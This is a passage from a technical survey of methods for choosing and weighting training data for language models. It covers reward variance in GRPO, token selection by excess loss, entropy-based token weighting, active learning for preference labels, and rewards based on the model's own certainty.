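The last column is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average strength of the training signal is proportional to this variance. If a share r of a group of G answers is right, the distances of the rewards from their mean add up to 2Gr(1 − r). For 8 answers, the total is 4 when 4 are right, 1.75 when 1 is right and 0 when all are right. Averaged over many groups, the total is 2(G − 1)p(1 − p), or 14p(1 − p) for groups of 8. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes a mixed group's total to 2G√(r(1 − r)), or 8 with 4 right answers and 5.3 with 1. This makes the curve flatter, but it still peaks at one half.

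*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives reward variance as an approximation of the learning signal and filters prompts by it. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the training program drops prompts with very high or very low success rates, then draws new ones until the batch is full. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average gain was 4.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training with the filter surpassed plain GRPO in fewer than half as many updates.

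But generating answers also takes compute. At a success rate of 0.95, about one group in three is mixed, so each usable group takes 24 answers on average. A calibrated estimate of the success rate, made before the policy generates any answers, could avoid much of this waste.

Success rates also change during training. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, followed a small Qwen model through GRPO. Easy questions soon stopped contributing to the updates, while hard ones improved slowly because the policy rarely found a right answer. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 answers contains a right one 8% of the time. They note that the true figure is probably lower, because answers to the same question tend to fail in similar ways. Their method, CoDaPO, scores each question by its error rate and the model's confidence, then repeats the highest-scoring questions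 in the batch. But they also found that confidence approached 1 during training for right and wrong answers alike. Confidence alone would therefore become less useful for selecting questions as training continued, whereas a success rate measured by a checker stays meaningful.

Even a measured success rate near one half doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. A policy asked to predict coin tosses will be right half the time, which gives the highest possible value of p(1 − p). The formula also gives success rates of 0.05 and 0.95 the same score, although the policy has much more to gain at 0.05. It does help filter out some questions with wrong answer keys. Few answers will match a wrong key, so these questions will usually have success rates near 0 and be excluded along with the hardest ones.

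### Generating questions at the right difficulty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the same principle to write questions. They start with two copies of a model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers each one 10 times. There is no answer key, so the Solver's most common answer takes its place. If a share a of the answers match it, the Challenger's reward is

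1 − 2|a − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when 5 answers agree, 0.6 when 3 or 7 do, and 0 when all 10 do. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems. Huang and colleagues keep those on which 3 to 7 answers agree, train the Solver with GRPO to match the majority answer, and repeat the cycle.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. It reached 45.0 with an untrained Challenger, so about two thirds of the gain came from training the Challenger. On three other models, training the Challenger added only 1.5 to 1.8 points. Removing the filtering lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average by 1.7 points on mathematics and 4.5 on general reasoning.

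The weakness of using agreement between answers to choose questions is that it doesn't measure accuracy. A question on which only half the answers agree may be a good one to learn from, but its majority answer is less trustworthy than one with near-unanimous support. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Huang and colleagues found that performance eventually declined at every model size, after one round for a model of 0.6 billion parameters and after three for one of 4 billion. Worsening labels are a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

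Selvendran and Zhang add a reward for disagreement among three solvers, two copies of Qwen3-4B sampled at different levels of randomness and one Llama-3.2-3B. If both Qwen solvers always answer A and Llama always answers B, no solver shows any uncertainty, but the disagreement score is 0.58 out of 1. The average score on three sets of harder problems rose from 44.4 to 45.7, while the GSM8K score fell by 0.6 points. The baseline appears to have had one fewer round of training, which may explain some or all of the gain. The disagreement reward changes which questions the Challenger writes but doesn't correct the labels, because the Solver still learns from majority answers.

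*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a similar system that checks answers by running code, which makes the labels more reliable but limits training to tasks that code can check. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero still scored higher than Absolute Zero on mathematics with all four models, perhaps because it trained on mathematics problems directly. Another objection applies whether or not the labels are reliable. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on models that use tools to examine images, argues that a solver's uncertainty shows how confused it is, not whether a question would teach it to use the tools.

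### Selecting tokens by excess loss

Supervised training usually has one answer per question and no group of answers to compare it with. The simplest measure of difficulty is the loss, −log p, but a token can have a high loss because it is new to the model, because it is wrong, or because it is unpredictable, like the first word of a sentence.

A *reference model* trained on clean data helps to tell these apart. In 2022 Mindermann and colleagues used one to choose training examples, in a method called RHO-LOSS, and in 2024 Lin and colleagues applied the idea to tokens in Rho-1. Both methods look for high *excess loss*:

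excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model = log(p_ref / p).

Some invented probabilities show how this works:

| Token | p, current model | Loss | p, reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model knows | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| A fact it has yet to learn | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| An arbitrary choice of word | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
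| The false date "1921" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Ranking by loss would put the false date first, but ranking by excess loss puts it last because the reference model assigns it an equally low probability. This depends on the quality of the reference model. A true but obscure fact that is missing from the clean data would also have an excess loss near zero, and a reference model trained on the same faulty biographies would give "1921" a high excess loss.

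*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a separate reference model. It compares the current model with an earlier version of itself and favors tokens whose loss has fallen. Because an important token's loss can stay high, it also scores how much attention the model gives to the prompt at each token. On models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method beat training on every token by up to 4.3% and earlier token-selection methods by up to 2.8%.

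The two versions of the model start out identical, so the first loss-based choices are close to random, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Later, a token's loss can fall as the model learns it, even if the token is false, a problem that an independent reference doesn't have. If the faulty biography is in the training set, "1921" may become more probable each time the model trains on it, and its score will rise.

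Su and colleagues make their reference model by fine-tuning the base model on a random tenth of the data. They then discard the tenth of examples whose loss rose most and the tenth whose loss fell most, and choose from the rest by the change in entropy. Without the discarding step, the average mathematics score dropped from 31.7 to 29.1. The benefit of removing the examples with the largest falls is surprising, since those examples have the highest excess loss. Su and colleagues describe them as near-duplicates that teach little. Many may also be examples the reference model was trained on, whose loss would fall simply because the model had seen them.

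### Weighting tokens by probability or entropy

Developers can also keep every token and change how much each one counts. *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies a token's loss by the probability the model gives it. The loss becomes

−Σ w log p, with w = p,

where training treats w as a constant. The reason is that the gradient of −log p is −1/p times the gradient of p, so very improbable tokens get a very large weight. Multiplying by p cancels it. The push on the token's logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p), the same curve as in RLVR. For a token at 0.01 it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, and for one at 0.95 it hardly changes. DFT therefore comes close to ignoring the tokens that ordinary SFT pushes hardest.

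Wu and colleagues contrast DFT with focal loss, an older method that gives extra weight to improbable examples. They argue that underfitting was once the main problem, but overfitting and memorization now matter more. DFT beat SFT on all five models they tested. However, SFT beat DFT on mathematics in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The benchmarks differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

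| Study | Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Diao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| Diao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

Data quality may explain this. Both later teams used solutions with correct final answers, and an improbable token in clean data is more likely to be worth learning.

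Diao and colleagues argue that entropy can distinguish between two kinds of low-probability token. The token may be new information if entropy is high, because the model spreads its probability over many options. Low entropy means the model concentrates its probability on something else, which they call a *confident conflict*. When they left out tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, the usual loss of general ability almost disappeared.

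The full method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens, divided by ln 20, the maximum possible. Suppose the model gives 0.98 to "1911" and 0.01 to each of two other years, one of them "1921". If the training text has "1921", the loss on that token is multiplied by only 0.04. On three models, EAFT came within 1 point of SFT on mathematics, and scores on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 to 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 to 6.0 for SFT.

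But the weight would be just as small if the model gave "1921" a high probability and the text had the correct date, so EAFT protects a model's errors along with its knowledge. Yu and colleagues describe RankTuner, which instead gives extra weight to improbable tokens where entropy is low. Which method is better depends on whether the model or the text is more reliable, and that can't be determined from the model's own probabilities.

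Liu and colleagues leave out the high-entropy tokens that EAFT favors, as well as tokens where the model's predictions have moved furthest from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. They aim to preserve a variety of answers for reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, Qwen3-4B solved 41.7% of problems in one attempt, compared with 41.0% after SFT. Given 32 attempts, it solved 68.4%, compared with 63.3%. Extra loss terms also kept the predictions for the omitted tokens broad and close to the original model's, so the selection may not account for all of the improvement.

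A model may lose little knowledge if these tokens are left out. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that high-entropy tokens are often connecting words such as "wait" and "alternatively", while nouns and numbers tend to have low entropy. If that is typical, EAFT gives much of its weight to words that connect parts of an argument rather than to facts.

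None of these weights can be negative, so they can shrink the push toward a wrong token but never reverse it, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. Their alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT and then learns how much of the resulting change to apply at each token and in each part of the network. It chooses these amounts, which can be negative, to minimize entropy. SCALE scored 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT on mathematics.

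Confirmation bias can occur here too. In Li and colleagues' simplified setting with one right and one wrong answer, minimizing entropy strengthens helpful changes if the model already favors the right answer, but harmful ones if it favors the wrong answer.

### A test with a fixed number of tokens

Many of these methods change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of tokens matters. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting* (Mualem, Pastor-Pérez and colleagues, September 2026) reports a more controlled test. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens and can predict several at once, instead of writing one token after another. The team trained two of them, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, on 600 examples for 300 steps, with exactly 32 tokens per example counting toward the loss. They chose those tokens either uniformly at random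 or with a probability proportional to 1 − p, p(1 − p) or p(1 − p)³.

The last formula can be derived from the effect of one small training step. A step of size η raises a token's logit by η(1 − p), which raises its probability by about ηp(1 − p)². Multiplying by 1 − p, the room left for improvement, and dropping the constant η gives p(1 − p)³, which peaks at p = 0.25. The formula therefore favors tokens that respond to training and still have much room to improve.

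The table shows the changes on 90 held-out examples, averaged over two runs. Larger falls in loss and larger rises in the probability of the correct token are better. The probability rows cover only tokens whose probability started below 0.9.

| Change in | Uniform | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, LLaDA-8B | −0.013 | −0.017 | −0.001 | −0.016 |
| Loss, LLaDA-1.5 | −0.015 | −0.019 | −0.003 | −0.018 |
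| Probability, LLaDA-8B | +0.013 | −0.013 | +0.052 | +0.032 |
| Probability, LLaDA-1.5 | +0.011 | −0.014 | +0.051 | +0.030 |

Choosing the least probable tokens reduced the loss most but made correct tokens less probable on average. This is possible because raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising one from 0.1 to 1. The p(1 − p) rule raised the average probability of correct tokens most but reduced the loss almost not at all. Only p(1 − p)³ beat uniform choice on both measures.

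Its advantage in loss is only 0.003, and the test did not measure whether the models solved more problems. Mualem and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate comparison, where the formulas also influenced which tokens the model could see. The 1 − p rule averaged 38.6% on four benchmarks, while three rules that favor middling probabilities averaged 40.5% to 41.1%. The gap between 1 − p and the others is fairly convincing, but the order of the other three could easily be due to chance.

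### Separating hard examples from wrong ones

Selecting the hardest examples can greatly increase the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and nearly all 500 are among the 1,000 examples with the highest loss. Training on only those 1,000 raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to almost 50%. A correctness estimate from a separate classifier, such as the error detectors described earlier, can help identify the mislabeled examples.

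| | Classifier: probably correct | Classifier: probably wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model finds it probable** | Already known, so little to learn | A confident error to drop or correct |
| **Model finds it improbable** | New or difficult, so worth training on | Probably a bad label to drop or check |

Arbitrary wording doesn't fit this table because it is neither right nor wrong. Excess loss works better for it, since a good reference model can't predict the wording either.

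Even an imperfect classifier could remove many errors. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long answers found 65% of false names, dates and citations while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. Suppose a developer uses it to filter 1,000 improbable names and dates, 300 of them false. At those rates, it would remove 195 false ones and 70 true ones. Of the 735 left, 105 would be false, so the share that is false would fall from 30% to 14%. The real improvement might be smaller, because the probe could make more errors on improbable names and dates than on a typical mix.

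However, the classifier's labels must come from outside the model, because a probe trained on agreement among the model's own samples would miss the model's confident errors.

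## The case for sending uncertain examples to annotators

Labels from outside the model cost money, whether they come from a fact-checker, a mathematician or a large model with web search. The goal of active learning is to spend that money on examples the current model is uncertain about. If a model already gets 9,000 of 10,000 examples right, and its confidence shows which ones, most of the value comes from labelling the other 1,000.

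### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called this approach *uncertainty sampling*. They wanted to recognize news stories on ten topics, each covered by less than 0.5% of the stories. If 1 story in 1,000 is about a topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. So they trained a simple classifier on three stories about the topic and applied it to 319,463 headlines. They labelled the four headlines with probabilities closest to 0.5, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until they had 999 labels. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

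That figure probably overstates the method's benefit. On six of the ten topics, the classifier trained on 999 chosen headlines beat the one trained on all 319,463, which suggests that the classifier made poor use of large datasets. Lewis and Gale suspected that its feature selection was the cause. Gains are also smaller when the classes are equally common. In an example from *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling and 73% with 30 chosen at random.

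With only two possible labels, the most uncertain example is always the one closest to 0.5. With three or more, the choice depends on the measure:

| Label probabilities | 1 − highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

A developer who looks for the smallest gap would label the top example, and one who uses either of the other measures would label the bottom one. Settles suggests using the gap to reduce classification errors and entropy to reduce log loss, but notes that experiments have given mixed results.

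### Uncertainty that a label can remove

A prediction of 50% may reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, or aleatoric uncertainty, which they can't. In the second case, annotators may be evenly split over which of two summaries is better.

Settles explains the difference by splitting a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is variation in the label itself, bias comes from the limits of the model type, and variance comes from training on a limited sample. Choosing the right examples to label can reduce only the variance.

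*Query by committee* tries to isolate that part. The developer trains several models on the same labels and looks for examples on which their predictions differ. One way to measure this is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

Two models that both predict 0.5 have zero disagreement, while two that predict 0.95 and 0.05 have a disagreement of 0.71 bits. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would rank the two cases equally because the average prediction is 0.5 in both. But disagreement within a committee of models can't reveal an error that all its members share.

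### Labelling pairs the model is sure about

DPO makes the language model a predictor of which of two answers an annotator will prefer. If r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference copy, the model's predicted chance that the annotator prefers answer 1 is σ(g), where

g = β log(r₁ / r₂).

The closer g is to zero, the less certain the model is. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) chose the pairs with the largest gaps, where the model was most certain, rather than the uncertain pairs that active learning might be expected to choose.

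In their full method for summarizing Reddit posts, they draw 8,192 posts and estimate the entropy of the model's summaries from 8 samples per post. They keep the 2,048 posts with the highest entropy, generate two summaries of each, and send the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to GPT-4, which picks the better summary. They then retrain the model on all the labels so far and repeat. Because the entropy estimate adds up log probabilities over every token, it tends to favor posts with longer summaries.

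The reason for labelling pairs with large gaps is that confident errors produce large DPO updates. Each update is weighted by the probability the model gave to the wrong preference. At a gap of 3, the model is 95% sure, so the weight is 0.95 if the annotator disagrees and 0.05 if they agree. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 either way.

On average, then, a confident pair gets a larger weight than an undecided one only if the model is wrong about confident pairs more than half the time. If the model were calibrated, it would be wrong about them 5% of the time and their average weight would be 0.09. The argument therefore holds only if the model's confidence is very unreliable, which is most likely early in training. Muldrew and colleagues did find many confident errors among the selected pairs. However, they restarted training from the original model after each batch, so at the start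 of each run every gap was zero and every weight was 0.5. Large weights could appear only later in each run, so they may not fully explain the results.

With 512 labels, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time when it was trained on the pairs with the largest gaps, compared with 56% for random pairs. Selecting by entropy alone gave 58%, and the full method gave 59%. Muldrew and colleagues report gains of 1 to 6 points for the same number of labels. Their results also imply a saving in labels, since 256 pairs chosen by gap did as well as 512 random ones on the summaries. But the standard errors were about 1 point, the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results.

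### Labelling only the close calls

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses the same gap in the opposite way. Its method, ADPO, sends an example to annotators when the gap is below 1.5, which means the model is less than 82% sure. Otherwise, ADPO trains the model on its own prediction as if an annotator had supplied it.

ADPO used about 32,000 labels instead of 62,000, a saving of 48%, and scored slightly higher on average across six benchmarks:

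| Method | Labels | Average score | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |

Ordinary DPO also needed only about half the labels to get nearly the same average, so the saving is less impressive than it looks. ADPO's higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, it averages 0.3 points below DPO with all labels.

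Most of ADPO's advantage also seems to come from the model's own labels. When Ji and colleagues ignored confident pairs instead of training on them, the average score was at most 58.50, even with 38,000 to 43,000 annotator labels. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 cut the number of labels to 16,000 but reduced the GSM8K score to 20.39.

Whether to label a pair with a gap of 3 depends on how often the model is right about such pairs. Paying for a label is usually a waste if the model is right 95% of the time, as it predicts. But if it is right only 60% of the time, ADPO would train on wrong labels for 40% of these pairs. Labelling a random sample of a hundred such pairs would show which figure is closer.

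### Measuring uncertainty about the gap

The size of the gap doesn't show how well the model knows it. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, estimate this from the model's gradients. Let φ be the gradient of g, the direction in which a label for the pair would move the model's parameters. Let V be the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs already labelled. The uncertainty score is

√(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ).

ActiveDPO favours pairs whose gradients differ in direction from those of the pairs already labelled. Suppose 101 labelled pairs have gradients of length 1, with 100 in the same direction and one at right angles to it. A new pair scores 0.1 if its gradient is in the common direction and 1 if it is in the rare direction.

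In each round, the model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO selects 50 of them, updating V after each choice to limit near-duplicates in the batch. To reduce computation, the team takes gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They prove an error bound for wide, fully connected networks, but not for the transformers they train.

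Lin and colleagues report higher average rewards than with random selection for three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, using the same number of labels. They give no figure for labels saved. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and also scored the results. Choosing pairs by the largest gap did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B. The team argues that large gaps reveal errors early on but later mostly belong to pairs the model already ranks correctly.

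Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts by uncertainty about the best answer. They measure this as the highest optimistic estimate among the answers minus the highest pessimistic one. If a good answer has an estimated value of 0.8 ± 0.05 and a bad one 0.3 ± 0.2, the difference is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. The large uncertainty about the bad answer doesn't matter, because even its optimistic estimate of 0.5 is below the good answer's pessimistic estimate. For language models, they estimate uncertainty with dropout. They report improvements of more than 13% over baseline methods with a limited number of labels, but not how many labels the method would save.

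Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how to learn the preferred answer in every pair with as few labels as possible. For this, it is enough to know whether the gap is positive or negative. They put a confidence interval around each estimated gap and define

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

A positive result means that the interval includes zero, so either answer could still be the preferred one. For example:

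| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Choosing the widest interval would select A, although its preferred answer is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would select C because its gap is closest to zero, although that gap is already known quite precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B.

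They also calculate how many labels this can save in a simplified problem with d pairs, where a label for one pair reveals nothing about the others. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Choosing the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

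Zhao and Jun's rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives for the same number of labels on a real dataset of human preferences, though they don't report how many labels it would save. The language model stayed frozen and only a linear layer learned from the labels, so it is unclear how much a fully trained model would benefit. Uncertainty sampling started slowly on this dataset but nearly caught up. It did much worse on artificial data with 40 difficult pairs that all depended on the same feature, because it used its labels on those pairs and learned little about the other 60.

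Very close pairs remain a problem because the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the gap ε quadruples the number of labels. The theory also assumes that there are no exact ties. If annotators are evenly split on some pairs, the rule will use all its remaining labels on them once it has settled the others. A developer could avoid this by dropping a pair when its interval shows that the gap is too small to matter.

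### Labelling steps and spans

An annotator could check a biography of Curie much faster by looking only at the uncertain names and dates. Checking a mathematical step takes longer than its length suggests, because the annotator also has to read the steps before it.

OpenAI used a form of active learning to collect the human step labels in PRM800K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes giving annotators *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but which reached the wrong answer, so the PRM must have missed an error in each one. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM supplying the labels, Lightman and colleagues estimated that active selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Muldrew and colleagues also look for confident errors, but they have to guess which pairs contain them because they lack the answer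 key that Lightman and colleagues could use.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a method that chooses solutions without using final answers. It gives the PRM several output heads and uses them as a committee. The training program skips solutions the heads are confident about and sends the rest to an expensive reasoning model, which labels their steps. The PRM trains only on those labels. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this one ignores steps after the first error. Because the heads share most of the network, they may make the same mistakes, so the PRM could be confidently wrong about some of the skipped solutions.

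### Dividing work between cheap and expensive checkers

A developer can also use a detector to decide which parts of a text need checking. Suppose the detector assigns each of 10,000 names and dates a probability of being wrong. If checking one costs $1 and leaving an error in place costs $20, a check is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.05. The developer accepts the items below that threshold and pays to have the rest checked.

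| Probability of error | Spans | Expected errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 60 | Accept |
| 0.04 | 2,000 | 80 | Accept |
| 0.20 | 1,500 | 300 | Check |
| 0.60 | 500 | 300 | Check |

If the detector is calibrated, the expected number of accepted errors is the sum of the accepted spans' error probabilities:

6,000 × 0.01 + 2,000 × 0.04 = 140.

If each span counts as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, its expected value is its probability of error. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected number of errors is the sum of these probabilities, even if errors tend to occur together. However, clustering makes the total less predictable. The standard deviation is about 12 if errors are independent, but it would be about 37 if the spans came in groups of ten with the same error probability and each group were either all right or all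 wrong.

The 2,000 checks would cover 600 of the 740 expected errors, compared with 148 for 2,000 random checks. If the checker had the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured for their web-search grader, it would miss about 116 of the 600 errors and wrongly flag about 221 correct spans.

Now suppose the detector is overconfident and reports one fifth of each true error probability. The group at 0.20 now appears to be at 0.04, so the developer accepts another 1,500 spans. The reported probabilities of the accepted spans add up to 88 errors, but the true number is 60 + 80 + 300 = 440. Always checking the 2,000 most doubtful spans would avoid this, since the ranking of the spans hasn't changed.

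### Unbiased estimates from selected labels

Examples chosen for their uncertainty are not representative of the whole dataset. In the original example, 30% of the checked spans are wrong, compared with 7.4% of all spans. Lewis and Gale noted in 1994 that measuring a classifier's performance from such a sample would need new methods.

*Inverse-probability weighting* solves this by giving every span some chance of a check and dividing each result by that chance. For example, if a span has a 5% chance of a check, it counts as 20 spans when it is checked. The table shows the expected results of one such plan:

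| Spans | Chance of a check | Checks | Errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 1,500 | 70% | 1,050 | 210 | 1.43 | 300 |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 270 | 1.11 | 300 |

The unweighted error rate among the checked spans is 491 / 2,000, or about 25%. The weighted total is 740 errors in 10,000 spans, which gives the correct rate of 7.4%.

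*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this weighting with the model's own predictions. Gligorić and colleagues (2024) use a similar method, *confidence-driven inference*, to combine human labels with those from a language model. For the error rate, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [f + (z / π)(y − f)].

Here f is the detector's estimate of the probability that the span is wrong, π is the probability that the span is checked, z is 1 if it is checked and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise. Because z averages π, the terms containing f cancel on average and leave the true error rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the detector is overconfident, as long as the checks are accurate. A better detector only makes the estimate more precise.

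The best plan for counting errors differs from the best plan for finding them. With calibrated scores and about 2,000 checks, the standard error of the estimated total is 45 if every span is equally likely to be checked, 44 under the plan in the table, and 34 if the chance of a check is proportional to √(f(1 − f)). This last plan checks about 11% of the safest spans instead of 5%, so it misses fewer of the errors in them.

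Weighting cannot correct for spans that have no chance of being checked, such as all those below a strict threshold. A small random audit avoids this problem. In the overconfident example, the detector's scores predict about 3 errors in a random sample of 300 accepted spans, but the audit would find about 14.

Preference models present a further difficulty because each label influences which pairs the developer labels next, and Zhao and Jun point out that the confidence intervals they use assume it doesn't. Their more theoretical algorithm therefore ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs chosen in its main stage and fitting the final model only to the new labels, which doubles the number of labels those pairs need.

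## The case for using a model's certainty as its reward

Active learning reduces the number of labels a developer has to buy, but for some questions nobody can supply a reliable label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions will become more common as models match or surpass human experts. A *certainty reward* needs no labels because it scores each answer using only the policy's own probabilities or the agreement among its samples.

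### Why confidence might be enough

If a model is right more often when it is sure, training that makes confident answers more common will also make right answers more common. The potential gain is clearest with voting, where the model is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer will almost certainly be the most common among 64 samples, so the rewards will match those from an answer key, and training can push the success rate from 40% toward 100%.

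The reward has to distinguish between answers to the same question. Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B show that confidence helps predict correctness, but this may be partly because confidence is higher on easy questions. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, so a score that reflected only the question's difficulty would give the policy no training signal.

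The idea had already worked in classification. *Entropy minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) trains a classifier on labelled examples while lowering the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled ones. Predictions are least certain near the boundary between two classes. Making them more certain moves the boundary away from the examples and into the gap between clusters, which helps if the clusters match the classes. *Pseudo-labelling* (Lee, 2013) instead treats the classifier's confident predictions as labels. In 2022 a team led by Jiaxin Huang applied a similar method to language models, fine-tuning them on the answers they gave most often.

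Reinforcement learning has traditionally rewarded high entropy rather than certainty, so that the policy tries many actions. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* that a policy learning from scratch needs this exploration, but a pre-trained language model already has useful abilities and may do better by committing to fewer options.

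### Six certainty rewards

Six methods from 2025 define certainty differently. In this table, V is the size of the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v, and H is the entropy at one position.

| Method | Reward for an answer | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Average over positions of −(1/V) Σ ln(V p(v)) | Ruling out most of the vocabulary |
| RENT | −(average of H over positions) | Few plausible tokens at each position |
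| EM-RL, token version | −(sum of H over positions) | Few plausible tokens, and short answers |
| EM-RL, sequence version | Sum of ln p over the tokens written | Probable texts, which tend to be short |
| RLSC | Product of p over the tokens written | The same texts, but with very different reward sizes |
| RLSF | Average gap between the top two probabilities, over the final answer's tokens | A final answer with no close rival |
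| TTRL | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Agreement, whatever the wording |

Intuitor's reward, called *self-certainty*, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's predictions. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Entropy weights each token by its probability and depends mostly on the likely ones. The two can disagree, as with these predictions over a vocabulary of four tokens:

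| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy (bits) | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.43 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Self-certainty is higher for the first row, where the model splits nearly all of its probability about evenly between two tokens. The second row is much more certain when measured by entropy or the top-two gap.

### The effect of length

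Suppose a policy writes a completion of 3 tokens and another of 6:

| Completion | Token probabilities | Raw probability | Sum of logs | Mean log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.504 | −0.685 | −0.228 |
| Long | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.420 | −0.868 | −0.145 |

Raw probability and summed log-probability favor the short completion because every extra token lowers them. Mean log-probability favors the long one because its tokens are more probable on average. A policy can also exploit the mean by adding tokens that are easy to predict.

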